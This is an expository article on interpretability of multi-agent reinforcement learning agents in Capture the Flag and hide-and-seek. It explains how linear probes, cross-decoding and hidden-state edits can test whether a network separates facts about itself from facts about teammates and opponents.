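# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents represent themselves and other players

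## Team games and the networks that play them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a number, the reward, which is higher the better things have gone. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used this method to build agents that play team games with teammates and against opponents. Each of these agents is a neural network that computes hundreds of intermediate numbers to turn an observation into an action. Some of these numbers encode facts about the game, such as who holds a flag or who is in an opponent's view. It is less clear whether the network represents facts about the agent itself separately from the same facts about its teammates and opponents.

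The main experiments date from 2018 and 2019. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Chen, Song and colleagues at Columbia University built a one-against-one version of hide-and-seek (*Visual Hide and Seek*, 2019). Few studies have examined what happens inside such agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet call interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, "anecdotal" in the multi-agent field (*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability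 in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### How an agent acts and remembers

A game runs in short time steps. The Capture the Flag agents received fifteen images a second, each 84 by 84 pixels, and responded to each with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every action, given what the agent has observed. If an opponent is close, for example, the policy might make "tag" very likely.

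Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected. The expectation comes from a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward still lies ahead. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return from that step onwards is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

and the value of a situation is the average return that the current policy would collect from there. The discount $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Jaderberg and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away, or about seven seconds, counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. An accurate value function for Capture the Flag should rise when the agent picks up the opposing flag and drop if an opponent tags it on the way home.

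Agents in both games see only part of what is happening, which is called *partial observation*. A Capture the Flag agent receives only the picture from its own position. The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues receive positions and velocities instead of pixels, but the software hides any object or player that is out of the line of sight or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. An opponent who ran behind a wall two seconds ago is no longer in the observation but is still dangerous. The best action therefore depends on past observations as well as the present one, so designers often add a recurrent network, as *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

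A recurrent network feeds its own earlier activity back into itself. In the simplest notation,

$$h_t = g(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation and $h_t$ is the *hidden state*: the internal activity that a network computes from its observations and, in networks with memory, carries from one time step to the next. The vanished opponent can leave a trace in $h_t$ long after leaving $x_t$. Both large projects used a standard recurrent design called long short-term memory, or LSTM. The hide-and-seek agents had one LSTM layer of 256 units. The main Capture the Flag agent had two LSTMs, one that updated at every step and a slower one that updated only once in several steps, together with an external memory store. The agents of Chen and colleagues had no memory at all, so their hidden state depends on the current image alone.

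In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Baker and colleagues used self-play, and in their reported experiments a single set of network weights plays every hider and seeker. Each copy acts on its own observation, which includes its team. Jaderberg and colleagues found plain self-play weaker and instead trained a *population* of 30 different agents in parallel, each for about 450,000 games. For each match, they drew four agents of similar skill and randomly assigned them to the red and blue teams. A teammate in one match could be an opponent in the next, so no agent could rely on a fixed teammate or colour.

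### The rules

The version of Capture the Flag used for training is a five-minute game between two teams of two players on a randomly generated map. Each team has a base with a flag. A player *picks up* the opposing team's flag by touching it, *carries* it home, and *captures* it by running into their own team's flag, which must be at its base. Players can also *tag* opponents. A tagged player drops any flag on the spot and *respawns* (reappears at their home base) after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up. The team with more captures wins.

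The game also awards points that depend on which player acts. Under Quake's default scheme, a player earns 6 points for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate captures it. Picking up the flag earns 1 point, and a teammate's pick-up earns nothing. The strongest agents, which the DeepMind team named FTW ("For The Win"), each learned from their own reward weights for thirteen such events instead of the default values. Training adjusted these weights to raise the team's chance of winning.

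In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, one to three hiders face one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. A match lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives the game's reward, which gives the hiders time to run or build. After that, every hider receives +1 at each step if all hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. This is a *team reward*, meaning every member of a team receives the same amount regardless of who earned it. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents receive no reward for building, but the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps.

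The Columbia game is smaller. One learning hider with a first-person view flees a seeker that follows a fixed script. The seeker goes to the hider if the hider is visible. Otherwise it goes to the hider's last known position, or patrols if it has none. The hider earns a small reward for each step it survives and receives a large penalty when the seeker touches it.

### The same event, different players

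Under these rules, how an agent should respond to an event depends on which player the event happens to. For example, when a blue player picks up the red flag, that player should run home and avoid opponents. Its teammate should clear the route or guard the blue flag, because the capture fails if that flag is missing. A red player should chase the carrier and tag it. An agent whose hidden state encoded only "someone has the red flag" could not choose among these actions.

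In hide-and-seek, every hider loses the same reward when a seeker sees any of them, so the reward at that step doesn't show which hider is exposed. But an exposed hider has to get behind something, while a hidden one may only need to stay put or push a box into a gap.

Holding a flag works in much the same way for every player: the carrier is slow to give it up, a tag makes it drop, and it matters where the carrier is heading. A network could therefore use the same units to represent flag-holding for all players and encode the carrier's identity in other units. It could also devote different units to each player. Either arrangement could support good play, so researchers have to examine an agent's hidden state, rather than just watch its matches, to tell which one it has.

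### Reading facts from a hidden state

The usual instrument is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that someone trains after the agent is finished. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the tool its name and stressed that it leaves the model under study unchanged. For a game-playing agent the procedure runs as follows. The researcher lets the agent play, saves its hidden state $h$ at every step, and takes the true answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Do I have the flag?", from the game engine. The probe then computes

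$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

a weighted sum of the hidden units, squeezed by the function $\sigma$ into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best match the true answers. The agent's own weights stay frozen. Finally the researcher tests the probe on games that played no part in the fitting.

Jaderberg and colleagues did this with 40 questions, each asked at five offsets in time from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for 200 facts in all. They used 4.5 million game situations and put each match entirely in either the fitting data or the test data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on a frame next to one it was fitted on would look better than it is.

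The probe is a weighted sum, kept deliberately simple so that it can do little computation of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, that a complex probe may compute the fact itself from scattered clues, so its success is poor evidence that the network had already done so.

Plain accuracy is a bad score for such probes because many of the interesting facts are rare. If the agent's teammate holds the flag in 100 of 10,000 frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time without detecting anything. *Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. This probe gets 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives right, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

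The other common score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUC*), uses the probe's numerical output instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A probe with an AUC of 90% ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, and a perfect probe scores 100%. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes that AUC requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and that a score of 50% always marks a useless classifier. This is convenient for comparing players, since one teammate and two opponents will not hold a flag equally often.

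Balanced accuracy and AUC can both overstate how reliably a probe detects a rare fact. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90 of the 100 frames in which the teammate holds the flag, but raises a false alarm on 495 of the other 9,900. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, yet about 85% of its positive predictions are wrong. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about AUC under severe class imbalance. A high score on a rare fact shows that the hidden state contains a good deal of information about it, but not that the fact can be read reliably at any given moment.

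### Why an untrained network belongs in the comparison

A probe may score highly because the observation already contains the fact, not because the network learned it. A network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it. In Capture the Flag, the screen displays the player's own flag status. Those pixels affect the hidden state of any network, trained or not, and a probe may recover the status from that state. A random recurrent network also keeps a fading trace of recent observations.

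In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network trained with reward to assemble drug-like molecules and found that its internal activity encoded properties such as size and polarity. Probes of an untrained network with the same architecture did essentially as well on every property, and the two scores for drug-likeness were within 0.005 of each other. The probes had picked up how the network takes in a molecule, and training had added almost nothing that they could detect.

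*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scanner and standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper shows that a similar analysis can recover, with some success, whether a film review is favourable from a language model with random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained network does better. All three game projects made some comparison of this kind. Jaderberg and colleagues probed an untrained copy of their agent, and Chen and colleagues report every probe score beside that of a randomly initialised policy. Baker and colleagues tested memory by training a small classifier to read from the LSTM how many of six boxes had slid out of sight to the left, and they trained the same classifier on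 a frozen random network for comparison.

Another check, the control task, keeps the trained network but replaces the true answers with random ones. If the probe still does well, it is flexible enough to fit anything, so its success on the real question means little. The control task detects a probe that is too powerful, but only a test on the untrained network can show that a fact came straight from the input.

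Even a clear lead over the untrained network doesn't show that an agent acts on a fact, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, activity can contain information that no later computation uses. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the part of the hidden state that carries the fact and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Research on agents in team games needs to establish how sharply they separate facts about themselves from facts about other players, and what causes that separation. A probe might recover both "I hold the flag" and "my teammate holds the flag" from the same activity, but the separation is sharper if different units or directions carry the two facts. Some separation might exist before any learning, because an agent's observation is already centred on the agent. Training might add more, because the game rewards players who respond differently to their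 own situation and to somebody else's.

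## What it means for a network to separate self from other

Saying that an agent separates itself from other players can mean that its hidden state contains each player's status, that its network uses separate codes for these statuses, or that its behaviour depends on them in different ways. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. All three are about *status variables*, which are facts about one player at one moment, such as "holds the flag" or "can be seen by an opponent".

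### Three claims

*Decodability* requires only that the network's hidden state contains the information. One linear probe recovers "I hold the flag" from the hidden state and another recovers "my teammate holds the flag", both on new games and with better accuracy than the same probes on an untrained network. Jaderberg and colleagues call this "knowledge", meaning that a linear classifier can accurately read a fact from the agent's internal state. The two probes may use entirely different units or almost the same ones.

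A network has *separate codes* for two players if it uses different units or directions in its hidden state to represent the same fact about each of them, such as whether that player holds the flag. Let $u_{\text{self}}$ be the average change in the hidden state between moments when nobody holds the flag and moments when the agent holds it, and let $u_{\text{mate}}$ be the corresponding change for the teammate. These two changes are roughly at right angles if the codes are separate, and point in much the same direction if the network uses a shared code. With a shared code, some other part of the hidden state must indicate which player holds the flag, or the network cannot distinguish the players. To establish either arrangement, a researcher has to compare the codes directly, for example by testing whether a probe trained to detect when one player holds the flag also works for another player.

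*Different use* is a claim about cause and effect. If $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ is the agent's policy in hidden state $h$, the claim compares two changes in behaviour:

$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = \pi(\cdot \mid h + u_{\text{self}}) - \pi(\cdot \mid h), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mate}} = \pi(\cdot \mid h + u_{\text{mate}}) - \pi(\cdot \mid h).$$

Adding $u_{\text{self}}$ should make the agent behave like a carrier and run for home, while adding $u_{\text{mate}}$ should make it escort its teammate or guard the base. Adding a random vector of the same length should have neither effect.

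If a network uses separate codes for itself and other players, information about each can be decoded from its activations. But a network can use information about itself and others differently without encoding it separately. In capture the flag, for example, an agent could represent having the flag with the same code for every player, plus a marker for which player has it. It could still run home when it has the flag and escort a teammate who has it.

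### Two networks with the same information

Suppose that a hidden state has only two units, and that two networks represent the flag as follows.

| Who holds the flag | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| I do | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| My teammate does | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Nobody does | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Ordinary probing cannot distinguish the two networks, because linear probes decode whether the agent or its teammate holds the flag with 100% balanced accuracy in both. In A, the agent holds the flag when the first unit is above 0.5, and its teammate holds it when the second unit is above 0.5. In B, the agent holds the flag when the second unit is above 0.5, and its teammate holds it when the first unit minus twice the second is above 1.

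*Cross-decoding* can test whether a network separates self from other. It involves training a probe on a fact about one player and testing it on the same fact about another. Here the probe learns to distinguish "I hold it" from "nobody holds it". The probe's direction points from the "nobody" state towards the "I" state, and its threshold lies at the midpoint.

In network A, this probe reads only the first unit, with a threshold of 0.5. When the teammate holds the flag, the first unit is 0, just as it is when nobody holds it. The probe therefore outputs "no" every time. It gets every positive case wrong and every negative case right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

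In network B, the probe's score is twice the first unit plus the second. The score is 5 when I hold the flag and 0 when nobody does, so the threshold is 2.5. When my teammate holds it, the score is 4, so the probe correctly outputs "yes". Its balanced accuracy on the teammate is 100%. Unlike network A, which has separate codes for the two of us, network B has a largely shared one. Its first unit indicates that somebody on the team has the flag, and its second indicates that the holder is me.

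The cross-decoding result depends on the negative examples used to train the probe. Suppose a researcher trains it to separate "I hold the flag" from everything else, including moments when the teammate holds it. In network B, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups then uses only the second unit. That unit is 0 both when the teammate holds the flag and when nobody does, so cross-decoding falls to 50% and B looks just like A. The question "Do I have the flag?" from the Capture the Flag study also groups these two cases together as negatives. To test for a shared code, a researcher would have to fit a new probe with "nobody holds the flag" as the only negative case.

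The reasoning behind cross-decoding comes from neuroscience. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives the example of a decoder that distinguishes brain responses to one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog. The decoder could succeed by using low-level features of the two images. If it also works on pictures of other cats and dogs, the brain region probably represents the categories. Similarly, if a probe trained to detect whether the agent itself is holding a flag also works for its teammate, the probe has picked up something about holding a flag in general.

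*Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to self and other in monkeys. Two monkeys took turns choosing between objects that gave juice with different probabilities, and each could watch the other. The researchers recorded 205 neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about reward. They trained a classifier to read an object's value while the partner was choosing. After the animals exchanged objects, the same classifier could read the value of the recorded monkey's new objects during its own turns. The reverse transfer did not work, which is a good reason to run cross-decoding in both directions. However, separate neurons predicted the monkey's own choice and the partner's. A single brain region can thus have a shared code for one fact and separate codes for another. A game-playing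 agent might likewise share a code for flag-holding but not for being visible.

### Codes that are partly shared

The angle between $u_{\text{self}}$ and $u_{\text{mate}}$ is 90 degrees in network A and about 27 degrees in network B. Real networks can fall anywhere between or beyond these. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how often a probe trained on one group errs on another:

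$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $\lVert u \rVert$ is the distance between the average positive and negative cases in the new group, $\sigma$ is the noise along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes the researcher moves the threshold to the midpoint of the new group. For a probe that points straight from one training average to the other, $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. If the distance is four times the noise, the error is about 2% when the codes are parallel ($\alpha = 1$), 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 50% when they are at right angles ($\alpha = 0$).

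When $\alpha$ is negative, the probe does worse than guessing. This happens if, for example, a unit's activation rises when the agent holds the flag and falls when its teammate holds it. The two players' codes are still consistently related, but with opposite signs, so a score well below 50% should not count as evidence of separate codes.

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found both kinds of transfer in people. They recorded 726 neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, while 21 patients used a joystick to chase prey on a screen. Many neurons responded to the positions of more than one character, but by one measure the codes for the player and the prey were nearly separate. Ten directions of neural activity captured 71% of the variation in the maps of the player's own position,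 but only 12% of the variation in the maps for the prey that the player went on to catch. Even so, a classifier trained to tell whether the player was on the left or the right of the screen was correct 73% of the time when applied to that prey's position. For the prey that the player did not catch, it was correct only 32% of the time, because the code was inverted. Two codes can therefore overlap little overall and still share the direction that encodes a particular fact.

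Counting the units that respond to each player can also be misleading. *Pragmatic representations of self- and others' action in the monkey putamen* (Rotunno, Reni and colleagues, 2026) sorted neurons in a movement-related brain region while a monkey and a human took turns grasping an object. Of the neurons that responded to the action, 65% did so only when the monkey acted, 13% only when the human acted, and 22% in both cases. That last group need not be a shared code. For example, a network could represent "I hold it" as (1, 1), "my teammate holds it" as (1, −1) and "nobody" as (0, 0). Both units respond to both players, yet the two codes are at right angles and cross-decoding gives 50%. This network is just A rotated and enlarged.

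Cross-decoding can fail even when the codes are related. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines a network that predicts moves in a board game. It describes the hidden state's representation of the board as a sum of products, each combining a vector for a square with a vector for the colour of the piece on it. A team-game agent could combine a vector for each player with a vector for that player's status in the same way. If the player vectors were at right angles, a probe for one player would fail on another even if the network used the same status vector for both.

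### Changing the hidden state

An agent can play well without encoding the facts a researcher expects, so good play does not establish that it uses information about itself and other players differently. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on tasks that required tracking a hidden condition, such as whether the number of 1s so far was even. The paper reports rare cases of high reward in which a probe could not recover the condition. An agent can also encode the condition and still perform poorly.

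One way to test for different use is to add a vector to the hidden state, as in the definition. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Using linear probes, they could read from the agent's memory which squares it would later step on and where it would push each box. Probes on the raw observation did much worse, so the information was not simply a copy of the input. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' own vectors to the memory to steer the agent onto the long one. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. Changing the route of a box was harder and worked in 56% to 81% of attempts.

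Sokoban has only one player, but the same procedure would work in Capture the Flag. While nobody holds the flag, the researcher would add $u_{\text{self}}$ in some runs and $u_{\text{mate}}$ in others, and compare where the agent goes. The researcher would probably have to repeat the edit, since each new observation shows that the agent isn't carrying anything. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step.

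Another method, *activation patching*, copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. Huang and Chang used it on an image network that counts objects in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025). In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the activity at an object's location with over 90% accuracy, but copying that activity from a different image didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same locations, yet patching could change the answer from one to two. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a fact has no influence on behaviour.

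A researcher can also erase a fact. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes studies that repeatedly train linear probes and remove the directions they find. Removing the "I hold it" direction from the two-unit network A would leave the teammate's code unchanged, but the same operation in network B would shrink the teammate's code from a length of 2 to about 0.9, because the two codes overlap. An agent built on B would become worse at responding to its teammate's flag as well as its own.

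The direction that a probe finds may also include parts that the network ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "true" or "false" into many smaller features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% and removing random ones changed 1%. An edit along a probe's direction could therefore fail to change an agent's behavior even if the agent uses the fact that the probe detects. A researcher would need to try other directions before concluding that the agent doesn't use it.

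Edits can also produce hidden states that never occur in play. For example, setting the first unit of network B to zero while I hold the flag gives (0, 1), which matches none of the three situations. Odd behaviour after such an edit would be weak evidence of how the agent normally works. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still gave a valid "true" or "false" after each edit.

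### Facts that exclude each other, and facts that do not

Only one player on a team can hold the opposing team's flag at a time, so if the agent has it, its teammate doesn't. A probe can therefore predict whether the teammate has the flag better than chance, even if the network represents only the agent's own status.

A network might have a single unit that is on when the agent holds the flag and off otherwise. In 1,000 frames, the agent holds the flag in 200, its teammate in another 200, and nobody in 600. A probe that outputs "the teammate holds it" whenever the unit is off gets all 200 positive cases right, but only 200 of the 800 negative cases, those in which the agent holds the flag. Its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. This rises to 100% if the researcher leaves out the frames in which nobody holds the flag, because the teammate then holds it whenever the agent doesn't. A fair test compares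 frames in which the teammate holds the flag with frames in which nobody does, and there the probe's balanced accuracy is 50%.

Monkey experiments show that a signal about the self can be mistaken for a signal about another. *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology* describes a study in which a monkey could give juice to itself, to another monkey or to neither. In one part of the frontal cortex, most neurons signalled only that the monkey's own reward was missing, whether the other monkey received it or nobody did. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* calls these "foregone rewards" in a self-centred frame of reference. Without the "neither" condition, the neurons would have looked as if they represented the other monkey's reward.

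An opponent may see the agent, its teammate, both or neither, and the agent may carry the opponents' flag while an opponent carries its team's. When two players are seen or carry flags at the same time, the network has to keep track of which fact belongs to which player. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for monkeys choosing between an offer on the left and one on the right. If the brain had one direction for value and an independent one for position, it could recover both values and both positions when two offers were present, but not which value belonged to which position. Completely separate value directions for left and right would solve the problem, but nothing learned about offers on the left would then carry over to the right. In all five brain regions studied, the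 value codes for left and right overlapped only partly, and in four the overlap was greater than zero.

The two-unit networks show the same difficulty if their numbers stand for "can be seen" instead of "holds the flag" and the first unit of network B cannot go above 2. B's state is then (2, 1) whether an opponent sees both players or only me. Network A's state is (1, 1) when the opponent sees both, which is unambiguous. Tests on a single flag would never reveal this weakness in B.

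### Facts about a team

A hide-and-seek network could have one unit for "a seeker sees at least one hider", which determines the team reward, and no information about which hider is seen. A probe trained to distinguish "I am seen" from "nobody is seen" would then transfer perfectly to a teammate, as it does in network B, even though this network doesn't represent any individual player's status.

Cross-decoding therefore needs a companion test, and a shared code for individual players has to pass both. The researcher trains a probe to identify which of the two players is visible, using only moments when exactly one of them is. Network B passes because its second unit marks the agent itself. The network that encodes only a team fact scores 50%.

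### Two identical players exchange places

Imagine two teammates, P and Q, that run copies of the same network. P is carrying the flag and Q is beside it. Now exchange everything about them: their positions, their speeds, the flag and the contents of their memories. If their observations are egocentric and include no name or number, P now receives exactly what Q was receiving, and its hidden state becomes exactly what Q's was:

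$$h_P(\text{after}) = h_Q(\text{before}).$$

A unit in this network can represent "the player at the centre of this observation holds the flag", but it cannot distinguish P holding the flag from Q holding it. "Self" in such an agent is a point of view that any copy of the network can occupy. If a unit did keep following P after P and Q were exchanged, the observation must have contained a label, such as a player number or a distinctive colour.

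If the players instead keep their own memories, P's hidden state may retain a trace of carrying the flag even though Q now has it. How quickly that trace fades would show how much the network relies on memory to represent its own status.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that runs the same network from its own position to choose an action and from the other player's position to infer that player's goal. The second run uses the same map but marks the other player's location as the agent's own, and it swaps the two players' goals in the input. Since the weights are the same, the separation between self and other lies in the inputs and in running the network twice.

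### An agent that copies its status display

If a Capture the Flag network merely passed the pixels of its on-screen flag display to its hidden state, its own status would be decodable from that state. The network might even have separate codes for itself and its teammate, because information about the teammate has to come from elsewhere in the picture. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares such cases to letters that fall into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word in any meaningful sense.

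A researcher can compare the agent with an untrained network, or hide the display to see whether the agent's memory retains a fact shown there. Neither test establishes whether the agent uses that fact. Even a signal copied from the display can make the agent run home. The agent would then be using information about itself and other players differently, even though the game's designers, rather than training, had separated that information.

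### Theory of mind, self-recognition and consciousness

None of the three claims implies that an agent has a theory of mind, which *At the heart of human communication* defines as the capacity to attribute mental states, such as thoughts, intentions and desires, to oneself and others. Holding a flag and standing in an opponent's line of sight are not mental states. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* cites two criteria that Quesque and Rossetti proposed for tests of theory of mind. A person must attribute mental states to others and must keep their own mental states distinct from those of other people. An agent with separate codes for flag-holding makes a similar distinction between physical facts, but it could do so without representing what any player believes or wants.

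Self-recognition usually means identifying oneself from the outside, as when an animal notices a mark on its own body in a mirror. An agent with egocentric observations doesn't need this ability to pick itself out from a group of players, because its input already comes from its own position.

The definitions concern only what information a hidden state contains, how the network arranges it and how it affects actions, not consciousness. Even Network A, which consists of two numbers, has separate codes for self and other.

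## Reading each player's status from the Capture the Flag agent

In work released in 2018 and published in *Science* in 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues applied linear probes to the hidden state of their FTW agent. They recovered facts about the agent, its teammate, its opponents and the two flags. The screen displays some of these facts, so it is hard to tell how much of this the agent had to learn.

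### Two recurrent networks at different speeds

At each step, an image-processing network condenses the picture into a list of visual features $u_t$. The fast LSTM uses these to update its hidden state $h^q_t$, while the slow LSTM updates its own, $h^p_t$, only once every $\tau$ steps. With some inputs left out, the updates are

$$h^q_t = g_q(u_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, h^p_t,\, h^q_{t-1}), \qquad h^p_t = g_p(h^q_{t-1},\, h^p_{t-1}),$$

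where $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's previous action and $r_{t-1}$ is the reward it has just received. Each agent in the population started with a random $\tau$ between 5 and 20, which training then adjusted. At fifteen steps a second, the slow LSTM therefore updated at intervals of between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds.

The fast LSTM's state sets the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws a random vector $z_t$. Further layers compute the action probabilities and the value estimate from $z_t$, not directly from either LSTM's hidden state. The slow LSTM's state sets a second distribution, which forecasts $z$ for the next $\tau$ steps. Training penalises the fast LSTM for departing from that forecast, which encourages the slow LSTM to hold information that stays useful for a while, such as where a flag fell.

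The probes read both hidden states but not $z_t$ or the external memory. They could miss a fact that the agent has stored in the external memory and not yet retrieved. They could also find a fact that never reaches $z_t$ and so has no effect on the next action.

Nobody gave the agent the labels that the probes predict, and the paper describes its knowledge of the game as emerging "purely through RL-based training". But training also included two side tasks, predicting upcoming rewards and learning to change the pixels on the screen. These tasks push the network to encode what it sees even when that doesn't help it win.

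### Forty questions at five moments

Each of the 40 yes-or-no questions had five versions, one for each time offset. The largest offset was 20 frames, or about 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's own observations. The table groups some of the facts the paper examines by whom they concern, and adds where the agent could get each answer.

| Whom it concerns | Question | Possible sources of the answer |
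|---|---|---|
| The agent | Do I have the flag? | Its status display; the reward for picking up the flag |
| The agent | Will I be in the opponents' base soon? | Its position and the route it is taking |
| The teammate | Does my teammate hold the opponents' flag? | Sight of the teammate, now or earlier |
| The teammate | Did I see my teammate recently? | Memory of recent images |
| The opponents | Does an opponent hold our flag? | Sight of the carrier, or of the empty flag stand |
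| The flags | Are both flags stray? | Sight or memory of where each one fell |

The question "Did I see my teammate recently?" is about what the agent itself saw, so a probe that predicts the answer correctly has not decoded the teammate's status.

For each of the 200 features, the researchers fitted a logistic regression probe and weighted the rarer answer so that "yes" and "no" counted equally. If both flags are stray in 1% of frames, for example, each of those frames counts 99 times as much as any other. The 4.5 million game situations equal about 1,000 five-minute matches from one player's viewpoint. The researchers split the matches into three groups and tested the probes on each group in turn after fitting them on the other two. Since the maps vary between matches, a probe could not score well from the player's location alone.

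A good score at an offset of 20 frames is weaker evidence of memory or foresight than it looks, because a player's status changes slowly. If an agent carries a flag for ten seconds, or 150 frames, then in 130 of those frames it was also carrying the flag 20 frames earlier. A probe that detects only the present status would therefore be right about the earlier status in 87% of those frames. Scoring the probe on frames just after a change would show whether the hidden state keeps a record of the earlier status.

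### What the probes recovered

The paper's text gives numerical scores for one question, whether both flags are stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. Probes of the FTW agent detected this with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play on Quake's default points. Jaderberg and colleagues give this result as an example of the FTW agent encoding facts about the past particularly well. Two dropped flags will rarely be in view together, so the agent presumably has to combine what it sees with what it remembers, or with what its screen displays.

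For the remaining questions, the paper charts each agent's scores and averages them over all 40, but not separately for self, teammate and opponents. Such averages would still need a correction for what an untrained network provides. Allchin uses a measure that could be adapted for this purpose. It is the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves,

$$\frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

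where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. To adapt it, a researcher would replace maj with the untrained network's score. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that probes of a trained agent score 98% on its own flag and 90% on its teammate's, while probes of an untrained agent score 90% and 60%. The agent's own status has the higher score. But training has supplied 8 of the 10 missing points for the agent's own status (80%) and 30 of the 40 for its teammate's (75%), so it has done about as much for one as for the other.

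The 21-point gap between FTW and the self-play agent is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the self-play agent had one LSTM instead of two, trained against copies of itself instead of a population, and learned from fixed points instead of evolved rewards. The DeepMind team also trained intermediate agents, one with population training but fixed points and a single LSTM, and another that lacked only the second LSTM. They compared how well these agents played, but reported probing results only for the self-play agent, the FTW agent and an untrained copy of FTW.

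Differences in play could also affect the scores. Allchin warns that a probe fitted on an agent's own games reflects both how well the network tracks a fact and which situations the agent gets into, and so adds a second probe fitted on random play. If the DeepMind researchers recorded each agent in its own matches, the FTW agent may have met stray flags in circumstances that were easier to recognise.

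The researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together. The FTW agent's states formed clusters that matched combinations of flag status, the type of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to respawn. The self-play agent's clusters were less distinct, especially for who held the flags. Single neurons in the FTW agent tracked some of these facts, including whether its teammate held the flag. We would expect clusters by flag status from an agent that understands the game well, but an agent that merely copied a flag display into its hidden state could produce them too.

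### The order in which facts appeared

Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the probes at several points during the 450,000 training games. The agent first learned about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. But by 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training, its hidden state already encoded whether its teammate held the flag.

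The order in which the agent learned these facts doesn't quite fit the idea that it learned about itself first and other players afterwards. Bases and flags aren't players, and facts about tagging, which also came late, presumably include some about the agent itself.

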